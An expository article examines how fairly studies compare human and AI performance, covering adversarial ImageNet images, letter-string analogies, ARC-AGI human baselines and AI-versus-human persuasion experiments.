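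Agreement above chance shows that these patterns contain something that people can connect with the machine's label. That refutes the idea that the labels are meaningless to people, but it doesn't show that people usually make the connection. With two labels to choose from, someone who recognised the connection on 48% of trials and guessed on the rest would score 74%. With 48 labels, chance is about 2%, so a person who matched AlexNet on five patterns would be well above chance while disagreeing with it on the other 43.

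Choosing the label "bagel" for an image doesn't show that people see a bagel. Zhou and Firestone doubt that many participants would have come up with the labels unprompted. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, but AlexNet has no way to express that difference. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also raises the question of whether people who can recognise the features in such images would use them to categorise things.

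Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and ran five new experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found much weaker agreement between people and machines, and it depended on the choice of images and the design of the experiment. For some well-known kinds of fooling image, they found no agreement. Zhou and Firestone had also doubted that people could decipher every kind. The fixed list therefore explains some of the strangeness of machine errors, but probably not most of it.

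Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) also limited people's answers, as well as their viewing time, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed 38 people photographs for about a fifteenth of a second and gave them two possible answers, such as "cat" and "dog", which were sometimes both wrong. When a photograph of, say, an aeroplane had been altered so that networks would call it a dog, people chose "dog" more often than chance predicts. People also made more mistakes on altered cats and dogs than on pictures where the same alteration had been applied upside down, so the alterations did more than spoil the image. With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtler changes also influenced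 people.

### Image comparisons in 2026

By 2026, ImageNet's official labels had become a bigger problem than the human baseline. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use for testing. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, far above the 0.3% that Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated from their sample. A third of the photographs had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing on the list.

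Some networks had learned the labeling mistakes. The most accurate one in the study, EVA-02, scored 91.3% with the old labels and 91.4% with the new ones. The study's breakdown of its scores implies that, excluding photographs with no valid category, EVA-02 reproduced the official label at least a third of the time when that label was wrong, which a person can't do by looking at the picture. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gained five points from the correction, reaching 77.6%. The old labels had therefore given networks trained on ImageNet an advantage over other systems, and presumably over people too.

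Researchers can also no longer assume that people label images more accurately than models do. Trained annotators accepted the answer of an older model, GPT-4o, about half the time on a set of difficult photographs where it had disagreed with them. Volkov and colleagues conclude that such models now routinely match or beat untrained crowd workers at labelling. Harder test sets don't avoid the problem, because a picture that every system gets "wrong" may be mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels are wrong in one part of ImageNet-Hard, one such test set.

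Newer comparisons have mostly moved to other tasks, with mixed results. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested eight models on images that defy common sense. People got 96% right, while the accuracy of even the closed commercial models fell by about 30% compared with normal images. At least one of the eight models, Llama 3.2, was old, so the newest systems may do better. *DistortBench* (2026) tested people and 18 models, mostly open-weight ones, on identifying how an image had been distorted. The best model scored 61.9%, above the average person's 60.2% but below the 65.7% scored by people's majority vote. There were too few human answers to be sure that the model is worse than the majority vote.

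## Letter-string analogies and other reasoning puzzles

Reasoning tests have often put an extra burden on the machine, whereas ImageNet's list of a thousand labels mostly burdened people. One example is the dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. It began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their analogy problems. Critics then used problems with a shuffled alphabet, and the models did worse than people. Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also tested counting.

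### The original problems

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and must change another string in the same way. If abcd becomes abce, for example, then ijkl should become ijkm, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. Harder problems require the solver to adapt the rule. If the second string is iijjkkll, the change applies to the final pair, which gives iijjkkmm.

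Webb and colleagues gave such problems to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and to the latest version of GPT-3. Both had to produce answers rather than choose from a list. The odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times as high for GPT-3 as for the students. If the students had got half the problems right, GPT-3 would have got about 64% right. Most of GPT-3's lead came from the easiest problems, where only the letters differ between the two strings. GPT-3 did worse without an opening line that told it to complete the pattern, but its score stayed within the students' normal range.

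Another 40 students tried number puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test in which the solver fills in the missing cell of a grid. The size of GPT-3's lead depended heavily on the response format. Its odds of success were 1.88 times the students' when both wrote out their answers, and 6.27 times when both chose from a list. In a test that asked which of two stories was more analogous to a third, the students clearly outperformed GPT-3, and 15 of 54 got every question right.

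Using digits instead of pictures probably didn't hold the students back, since their error rates were close to those of 80 people who had solved the usual picture version in an earlier study. Neither group was necessarily at its best, though. GPT-3 beat the average student on the number puzzles, but one of the 40 students solved them all, so GPT-3 didn't exceed what people can do.

### A shuffled alphabet

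Damian Hodel and Jevin West (*Response*, 2023) and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) suspected that GPT-3 had learned from similar problems in its training data. They tested this with counterfactual tasks, a term used in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) for tasks that need the same reasoning as a familiar task but change one of its usual assumptions. That paper had tested GPT-4 and three other models on counterfactual tasks in areas such as logic, programming and drawing. The models mostly beat chance but did worse than on the familiar tasks, which suggests that their skill depended partly on familiar conditions.

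For letter strings, the assumption to change is the order of the alphabet. One of the shuffled alphabets in the dispute is xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse. If xylk becomes xylw, the last letter has again moved forward one place, because w follows k in this alphabet. The same rule turns rqah into rqav, because v follows h. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer rqai. Some problems use steps of two places, so that xylk becomes xylb and rqah becomes rqag.

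Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT models fell well behind people on problems like these, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Their fuller paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), compares 1,876 human answers to the simplest type of problem with 2,140 from GPT models, using alphabets with 0 to 20 letters moved. It also includes a comprehension check, which gives the model an alphabet and asks which letter comes after a given one. The check is sensible because a model that can't answer it would fail the analogy however well it reasons.

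More fundamentally, Hodel and West did not accept without evidence that human standards suit language models, so they compared the models with people only for the sake of argument.

### Analogy or counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet. This takes precise counting, which language models of the time were known to be bad at. They recruited people through Prolific, a site that pays research participants, and tested 99 on problems with one-place steps and 97 others on problems with two-place steps. Each person saw one worked example, which didn't use the shuffled alphabet, and then answered six problems in their own words. Participants earned $3 for a session of up to ten minutes, with no bonus for accuracy.

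GPT-4, which had to answer without explanation, did significantly worse than people. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people. It often used code to find the letters' positions, although nobody had told it to. When it got a problem right, it usually explained the rule correctly too.

This is good evidence against the idea that GPT-4 could solve only problems like those in its training data. It is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because the two versions differed in more than code. The code version could reason at length before it answered, while the plain version couldn't write out any working. When the code version didn't give a definite answer, the researchers reran it until it did. It also attempted only 120 problems, compared with 600 for the plain version, so the test could have missed a modest gap between it and people. A third version, with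 written reasoning but no code, would have helped separate these explanations.

Difficulty with counting also seems unlikely to explain failures on one-place steps. To find what follows h, the solver only has to locate h in the printed alphabet and read the next letter, the same skill that Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check tests. Two-place steps take a little more work, and both people and plain GPT-4 found them harder.

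Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of steps, but can glance back at the alphabet as they go. The same demand may therefore add almost no difficulty for a person but a lot for a model. Whether to make allowance for it depends on what "analogical reasoning" means. Webb and colleagues think of it as finding the rule and mapping it onto a new case, so handling a strange alphabet is a separate skill. Lewis and Mitchell were interested in whether the ability carries over to unfamiliar material, so a solver who can't handle a strange alphabet has failed part of the test.

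The two sides argued mainly about what had held the model back. But the 2022 paper claimed that the model had matched or beaten people, and the points the students lost matter most for that claim. Nobody gave the students practice to see how much their scores would rise. The dispute doesn't undermine the narrower finding that GPT-3 did about as well as typical students who were new to the problems.

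### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Counting may be an auxiliary task demand in the letter-string test, as knowing the list of labels was in ImageNet. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes such demands from ordinary difficulty. Bigger numbers make an arithmetic test harder without requiring a different skill, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand because the solver must also interpret a story.

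The clearest example is grammar. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so a tester can calculate whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is more probable without asking the model anything. Alternatively, the tester can show the model both sentences, ask which is better English, and have it reply 1 or 2. Both methods are meant to measure knowledge of grammar, but the second also requires the model to understand the question and connect its knowledge to a number.

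Hu and Frank tried both methods on 13 open models. Measuring probabilities generally gave higher scores than asking directly. Two of the five model families did little better than guessing when asked directly, so a tester who used only that method would have concluded that they knew almost no grammar. The difference between the methods tended to shrink as models got larger. Hu and Frank found a similar pattern with Webb and colleagues' number puzzles, where smaller models' scores fell more when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one. The pattern was less clear on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, because the larger models often preferred that answer.

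In one of their verbal tests, Webb and colleagues had people choose an answer, but took GPT-3's answer to be the option to which it gave the higher probability. Nobody can read a person's probabilities this way, so people had to understand the question and respond to it, a demand the model didn't face. This is a reasonable way to look for a model's underlying competence, but a poor way to show that the model does better than people under equal conditions.

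Instructions can create the same kind of imbalance in people's favour. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, they matched or beat people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The human advantage in the original study therefore came at least partly from the preparation.

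### Long puzzles without a human baseline

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles that can need very long answers. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023. Models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. The paper presented this as a sign of basic limits in how these models reason.

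Shojaee and colleagues didn't test any people. Their results show where the models failed, but not that people reason better, because people might fail on smaller puzzles. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves. A solver who gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and whose slips are independent, has only a 36% chance of writing them all out correctly. At 99% per move, the chance is about 1 in 29,000. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly could easily fail it through boredom or a copying error.

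In his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that the longest answers hit the models' output limits and that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He reported that models could write a short program to print the moves for the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi. This spares them from writing out every move, but the program is a standard textbook exercise that they may have memorised.

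But length doesn't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Giving models the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. These are real weaknesses in the models of early 2025, though it isn't known whether people share them. To find out, a tester would have to ask people to write their moves in the same notation, because people moving real discs could see the state of the puzzle and wouldn't have to remember it.

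### People and models side by side in 2026

Several newer studies did test people. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used riddles, some with the trick removed. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models to grade solutions to maths problems. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a guessing game with coloured buttons. The studies differed in how closely they matched the conditions for people and models.

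| Study | People | What people did | What models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fascendini and colleagues | 100 adults at Princeton | Six riddles on paper, no time limit | One riddle at a time, no extended reasoning |
| Sun and colleagues | 195 US adults on Prolific | Solved three easier problems and graded nine solutions | Easier and harder problems, high reasoning effort |
| Guiomar and colleagues | 46 people in a live competition | 100 games each on a graphical screen | The same game in text, some with extended reasoning |

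#### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues gave nine models 30 pairs of riddles, each made up of a genuine riddle and an altered version that needs no trick. In one genuine riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, mostly because they answered as if there were a trick. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones.

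Memory explains much of the models' pattern of results. Given the first 40% of a genuine riddle, some models could recite much of the rest. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and to fail the altered version. The researchers excluded the few human answers from people who already knew the riddle, but they didn't apply the same rule to models, so the genuine riddles are a poor way to compare human and model reasoning.

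The altered riddles are a better comparison, but people still had some advantages. They had unlimited time to think, while the models ran without extended reasoning. Each person also saw three riddles of each kind in random order, which may have hinted that some were straightforward, whereas a model saw each riddle alone. Either difference could account for some of the human lead. The study therefore shows that a riddle's familiar form easily leads models to wrong answers when they run without extended reasoning, but it doesn't show that they would still make this mistake with it.

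The average also doesn't show how well the best model did. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of the riddles correctly. Half the riddles were genuine and half were altered, so even if it got every genuine one right, it must have got at least about 82% of the altered ones right, slightly above the human average.

Human scores also depended on which answers counted as correct. The original plan was to accept only the standard answer to each riddle, which would have given people 36.7% on the genuine riddles. Accepting other logical answers raised that by about 14 percentage points.

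#### Right answers with bad reasoning

Sun and colleagues spoiled the reasoning in correct solutions to maths problems without changing the final answers. They shuffled the steps, deleted one, removed a necessary fact from the question, or replaced the argument with circular nonsense. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution in which a man had to have 20 trucks because 20 preserved the "internal harmony" of his collection.

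The human baseline here is unusually careful. People and models used the same grading scale and saw the same six graded examples. People could use calculators, earned $10 plus ten cents for each correct item, and took about 38 minutes. They solved 80.8% of the problems themselves and caught 74.5% of the spoiled solutions. All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but the share of spoiled solutions they caught ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5.

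Sun and colleagues emphasise that people's scores for solving and grading differed by only about 6 points. Claude Fable 5's scores differed by at least 11 points, but it was better than people at both tasks. A small difference is less impressive when it comes partly from solving fewer problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro also caught more of the spoiled solutions than people did, at about 79%.

The remaining mismatch mostly disadvantages the models. People graded only problems based on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while the models' overall scores include harder competition problems, on which they graded worse. On identical items, the weaker models would probably trail people by less, and Claude Fable 5 would probably lead by more. People were also stricter in general. They marked down about 17% of the good solutions, compared with at most 9.5% for any model, so they may have marked down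 some flawed solutions because they were strict, without spotting the flaw.

People scored close to chance on solutions with a missing step, and every model did badly on them too. These results may reflect the instructions more than reasoning ability. The grading scale mentions logical leaps, but none of the six examples gives a missing step as the reason for a low mark. A grader could reasonably decide that an obvious step doesn't need writing down.

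Even so, the models are biased towards solutions with correct final answers. The researchers took solutions with flawed reasoning but correct answers that four open models had accepted, and changed only the final answer to a wrong one. The models then rejected between 50% and 87% of them, although the reasoning was unchanged. This test compares each model with itself, so a flawed human baseline cannot explain the result.

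#### Choosing evidence and using it

Guiomar and colleagues' game has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. A player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, while some of them become unavailable at random, and then has to say which one favours red. Every button starts with a 25% chance of being the right one. If a player presses A and sees red, its chance rises to 37.5%:

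(0.9 × 0.25) ÷ (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.375

If the player sees green, it falls to about 6%. The best strategy is to always press the most likely available button and name the most likely one at the end. A perfect player would win 67.8% of games.

People won about 61% of the time, roughly level with the best models. Guiomar and colleagues also worked out where each player lost points. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won with the evidence the player had gathered. If that rate fell short of the perfect score, the gap was due to poor choices of button. The rest of the player's losses were due to poor use of the evidence. People lost 1.5 percentage points to the first and 5.8 to the second, while models with extended reasoning lost 5.1 and 2.9 on average. These models were worse than people at gathering evidence, but most were better at using it.

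The different interfaces could have contributed to both results. The screen stopped people from pressing an unavailable button, but a model could name one and waste the round. Wasted rounds would leave the model with less evidence, which would count as choosing badly. The interfaces can't be the whole explanation, because people still followed the best strategy more closely than models did when the comparison included only valid choices. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, wasn't significantly worse than people at choosing.

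The human weakness at the final decision is harder to interpret because each model's prompt contained a written record of every earlier button and colour. Anyone who had to remember up to 15 results would lose points through forgetting, even with a perfect grasp of probability. Giving people the same record would show how much of their 5.8-point loss was due to memory. The models in this study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the newest, so current models may not share their trouble choosing evidence.

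## ARC-AGI grid puzzles: average people or a panel

More than 2,600 people have tried the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, but it is difficult to decide which human score to compare with an AI's. On the scored puzzles of the 2025 version, the average tester solved about half, but the leaderboard gave the human score as 100% because each puzzle had been solved by at least two testers.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to test how well people and machines handle unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result. An easy rule might be that objects fall to the bottom. In one harder puzzle, each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.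 Solvers need basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, but no language or factual knowledge.

### Three rounds of human testing

LeGris, Vong and colleagues tested people online on the first version in *H-ARC* (2024). ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, tested people in person on the two later versions. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests for the second version, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes those for the third, which used interactive games instead of single puzzles.

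| | First version | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,729 online workers | 407, mostly in San Diego | 486 in San Francisco |
| Pay | $10, with a possible $1 bonus | $115–150, plus $5 per solved puzzle | $115–140, plus $5 per solved game |
| Time | No limit per puzzle | 90-minute session | 90-minute session, at most 30 minutes per game |
| Attempts | Three | Two, for the rule on which puzzles to keep | One, but players could restart a level |
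| Exclusions | None for dropping out | Views of five seconds or less | Low-effort sessions and very short plays |
| Average | 64.2% of evaluation puzzles | 66% of test grids | 42% of plays of the public games |
| Panel | At least one person solved 98.8% | At least two people solved 100% | At least two people solved 100% |

In the online study, each worker completed a tutorial and a quiz, then usually five random puzzles. They used an on-screen editor to colour cells, copy blocks and undo mistakes. On the 400 evaluation puzzles, the harder of the two public sets, average accuracy was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. AI systems normally get two attempts, so 60.2% is the closest match. Even that comparison slightly favours people, because they learned that their first answer was wrong before they tried again.

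About a quarter of the workers on the evaluation set quit early. LeGris and colleagues estimated that the three-attempt average would have been 55.9% if the quitters had failed all their remaining puzzles, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Effort probably mattered too. A third of the workers solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, but a sixth solved none, and about 9% of wrong answers were copies of a grid already on the screen. LeGris and colleagues say their averages show how a typical paid worker performs at that rate of pay, not what people are capable of.

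### How an average of 60% becomes nearly 100%

Suppose that ten people try each puzzle and that each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The average score is 60%. A puzzle fails the two-solver standard only if nobody solves it or exactly one person does:

chance that nobody solves it = 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

chance that exactly one person solves it = 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.0016

chance that at least two people solve it ≈ 1 − 0.0017 ≈ 99.8%

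The same people with the same answers therefore score 60% as individuals and 99.8% as a panel.

Real puzzles aren't all equally hard, and this lowers the panel's score. If each person had a 90% chance on half the puzzles and a 30% chance on the other half, the average would still be 60%. At least two people on the panel would solve practically all the easy puzzles but only 85% of the hard ones, or about 92.5% overall. The online study found this kind of spread. Its 400 evaluation puzzles included 22 that everyone solved and five that nobody did. If all the puzzles had been equally hard, chance would have produced about five that everyone solved and probably none that nobody solved.

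Pooling results as a panel does raises machine scores too. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best entry solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one team. Comparing one AI system with a panel of people is like comparing one person with all of those entries combined.

### Keeping only the puzzles that people solved

In their online study, LeGris and colleagues tested every puzzle and found that at least one person solved 98.8% of them. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2, however, follows from how ARC Prize chose the puzzles. It tried out 1,848 test grids on people and dropped any puzzle that fewer than two of them could solve.

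This is a sensible way to build a test, because a puzzle that no person can solve may be broken. Two independent solvers show that people can find a puzzle's answer without special training, which an average of 60% can't show for any particular puzzle. LeGris and colleagues also argue that the share of puzzles that at least one person can solve is closer to human competence than the average is. That is reasonable if "human competence" means what some human can do, but it doesn't show that any one person could solve the whole set.

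*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, objects to putting the panel's 100% on a leaderboard beside the scores of single AI systems. Its author estimates from ARC Prize's own chart that an average of 4.8 people solved each of the 120 puzzles used to score commercial models. If nine or ten people tried each puzzle, the average tester would have solved between 48% and 53%. Other averages for ARC-AGI-2 are higher. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 forum post, gives 60% for "typical humans off the street". Chollet and colleagues report 62% for all the test grids they tried out, 66% after selection, and 75% when they grouped the results by puzzle. The LessWrong author suspects that easy training puzzles raise the 75% figure. The estimate of about 50% is the most relevant for comparison with AI scores because it covers the puzzles that the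 models took.

The LessWrong post also points out that a puzzle can pass the two-solver test by luck. If only one person in nine could solve a puzzle, a group of nine testers would still have a 26% chance of including at least two solvers. The average for the puzzles that passed is therefore slightly too high, and new testers would probably do a little worse.

The pay scheme, by contrast, lowered the average. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn the most by giving up quickly on hard ones. Any puzzle they looked at for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so giving up on it after that counted as a failure. With a fixed set of puzzles and more time, the same people would probably have scored higher.

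The post also suggested that some puzzles might have several equally good answers, and predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8%, so only a few of the puzzles can depend on luck in choosing among equally good answers.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the single puzzles with 135 turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. Each game has several levels that get harder.

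ARC Prize again kept only games that at least two people finished, usually out of about ten. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games. In total, people finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The hidden games that determine official scores are harder, so people probably finish them less often.

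The 42% figure also excludes people who rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones. *ARC-AGI-3* says they did this because they misunderstood the pay scheme, though at $5 a game, rushing may have been a sensible response to the scheme. Excluding these sessions makes sense for measuring what people can do, but it makes the sample less typical of how people behave.

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 measure efficiency as well as completion. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The formula squares the ratio of human to AI actions, so a system that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline, but switched to the median because one lucky early choice could set an almost unbeatable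 standard.

A score of 100% therefore means finishing every level about as efficiently as the median person who completed it. Most testers didn't finish. In a five-level game, a person who matched the baseline on four levels and then got stuck would score 67%.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it reported that people could solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to get the result they wanted. The comparison did exaggerate the gap, because the human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. momom2 estimates from the published graphs that people would average somewhere between 40% and 80% on the AI's scale. That is a rough guess, but the gap is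 very large even at 40%, which is 80 times the 0.5% scored by Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch.

### What people saw and what models received

In ARC-AGI-3, people and models got the same short prompt and list of available actions, and neither learned that this was an ARC test. ARC Prize says they got "identical information", but people saw a coloured picture while models received a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, mainly determines how well models do.

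*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the number format wasn't the obstacle. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness (supporting software) that researchers at Duke University built. The number format was the same in both cases. However, the harness let the model write code to retrieve and transform earlier screens, which may have made them easier to interpret. On another game the model scored 0% both ways, so the harness wasn't a general solution.

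Memory made a larger difference. In the standard test, a model lost its hidden reasoning after each move and kept only what it had written in its replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of one game when it could keep that reasoning and compress its long history. No leading model had got past the first level of that game under the official conditions.

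ARC Prize then tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard test and 99.9% when the model kept its reasoning. At the lowest reasoning setting, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%, so most of the points the model lost in the standard test were lost because it didn't keep its reasoning.

ARC Prize keeps the standard test because it treats models from every company alike. The version that lets a model keep its reasoning between moves is fairer for comparison with people, because the human testers could remember their earlier thinking. It may still give the model some advantage, because the testers had no scratch pad and had to rely on memory. They also had to finish within 30 minutes, whereas a model's score doesn't depend on how long it thinks.

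*ARC-AGI-3* reports a different limit for models, which ARC Prize stopped once they had used five times the human number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn only 4% anyway. But a stopped model also lost the chance to try later levels, which were worth more.

### When AI passed people

The date on which AI overtook people at these puzzles depends on which human figure one uses.

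| Human baseline | First version | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tester | About 60%; OpenAI's o3 passed it in late 2024 | About 50%; GPT-5.2 reached it with 52.9% |
| Best single tester | 98%; Claude Fable 5 had passed it by June 2026 | No figure, since each person tried only part of the set |
| Panel | 100%; no model has reached it | 100%; no model has reached it |

A preview of o3 scored 76% on the first version of ARC-AGI at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at $20,000. Chollet and colleagues describe this as passing the "nominal human baseline" for the first time. The model scored higher than the average online worker, although the workers were tested on a different set of puzzles. It scored lower than two people who had checked the original hidden puzzles and got 97% and 98%.

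ARC Prize (2025) reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) still counted the puzzles as a lasting human advantage, citing AI scores from 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

Models from three companies scored similarly in ARC Prize's results for November 2026. All three scored 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% and 99.1%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8% and 97.7%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that an open-source system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner.

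These models clearly outperform the average tester on ARC-AGI-2, and the remaining gap to the panel's 100% doesn't show that any person is better than they are. To test that, strong human solvers would have to attempt all 120 puzzles. They should probably practise first, because the models may have, and most of the human testers hadn't. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the standard ARC colours for the numbers in the grids, although nobody had told it which colours they stood for. ARC Prize took this as a sign that the training data contained a lot of ARC material.

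GPT-6 Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 extends to efficiency. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median for people who completed the level, and it used about half as many on average. Its best run cost roughly $340 per game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. ARC Prize also recorded the fewest actions that any tester needed, which would be the figure to use for a claim that Astra learns new games faster than the best human players.

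## AI persuaders against crowd workers, debaters and canvassers

Researchers who compare AI with human persuaders have tried harder than the designers of ARC-AGI to recruit strong human participants. Early studies mostly used crowd workers. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited tournament winners, elite debaters and professional canvassers, and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. AI changed people's attitudes by 8.2 points more than ordinary crowd workers did, but by only 4.6 points more than the debaters did, which reduced AI's lead by almost half.

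### Earlier comparisons

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, put 900 people into ten-minute typed debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds of the opponent ending up closer to its side were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human opponent.

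The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal facts than without them. Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) because the difference was no longer significant after they fixed a calculation error (P = 0.07). GPT-4 with personal facts still beat people, but the study can't show that the facts were the reason.

The human debaters in the 2024 working paper *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* had little incentive to win, since they were paid a flat £2.50 for one debate. They learned which side to argue just before writing their opening, for which they had four minutes. Except when GPT-4 had personal facts about them, people tended to move towards the side they were arguing themselves, so the human debaters mostly failed to persuade their opponents. GPT-4 had a handicap too, because its prompt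 limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, and people wrote more than it did.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers, who could win money for accuracy, answered ten two-option questions while a persuader tried, by live chat, to steer them towards the right answer on some and the wrong answer on others. They gave the answer the persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a person. A quiz taker who ignored the persuader would have given that answer about half the time, so human persuaders added about 10 percentage points and Claude about 17.5.

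That lead depended on the model and on how long the quiz had been running. Claude was about 13 points ahead on the first question, but its lead shrank by about a point with each further question. DeepSeek v3, tested in a follow-up, had no significant lead over people overall. The bonus gave the human persuaders a motive, but they were still untrained crowd workers. They wrote only about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, which suggests that the bonus alone didn't get their best effort.

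In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with eight American political consultants. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, arguing for or against positions on vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations. Most of the nearly 5,000 participants read messages by either the consultants or GPT-4. The messages GPT-4 wrote without being told to play a partisan role moved readers about 2 to 3 points further on a 100-point scale than the consultants' did.

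GPT-4's advantage came from the right-leaning messages, while it and the consultants did about equally well on left-leaning ones. All eight consultants were Democrats. The researchers also point out that consultants rarely write in this format and may normally spend weeks or months on their material, often in groups. Each position had only three human messages, so a single poor draft could lower the consultants' score, and adding more readers wouldn't fix that.

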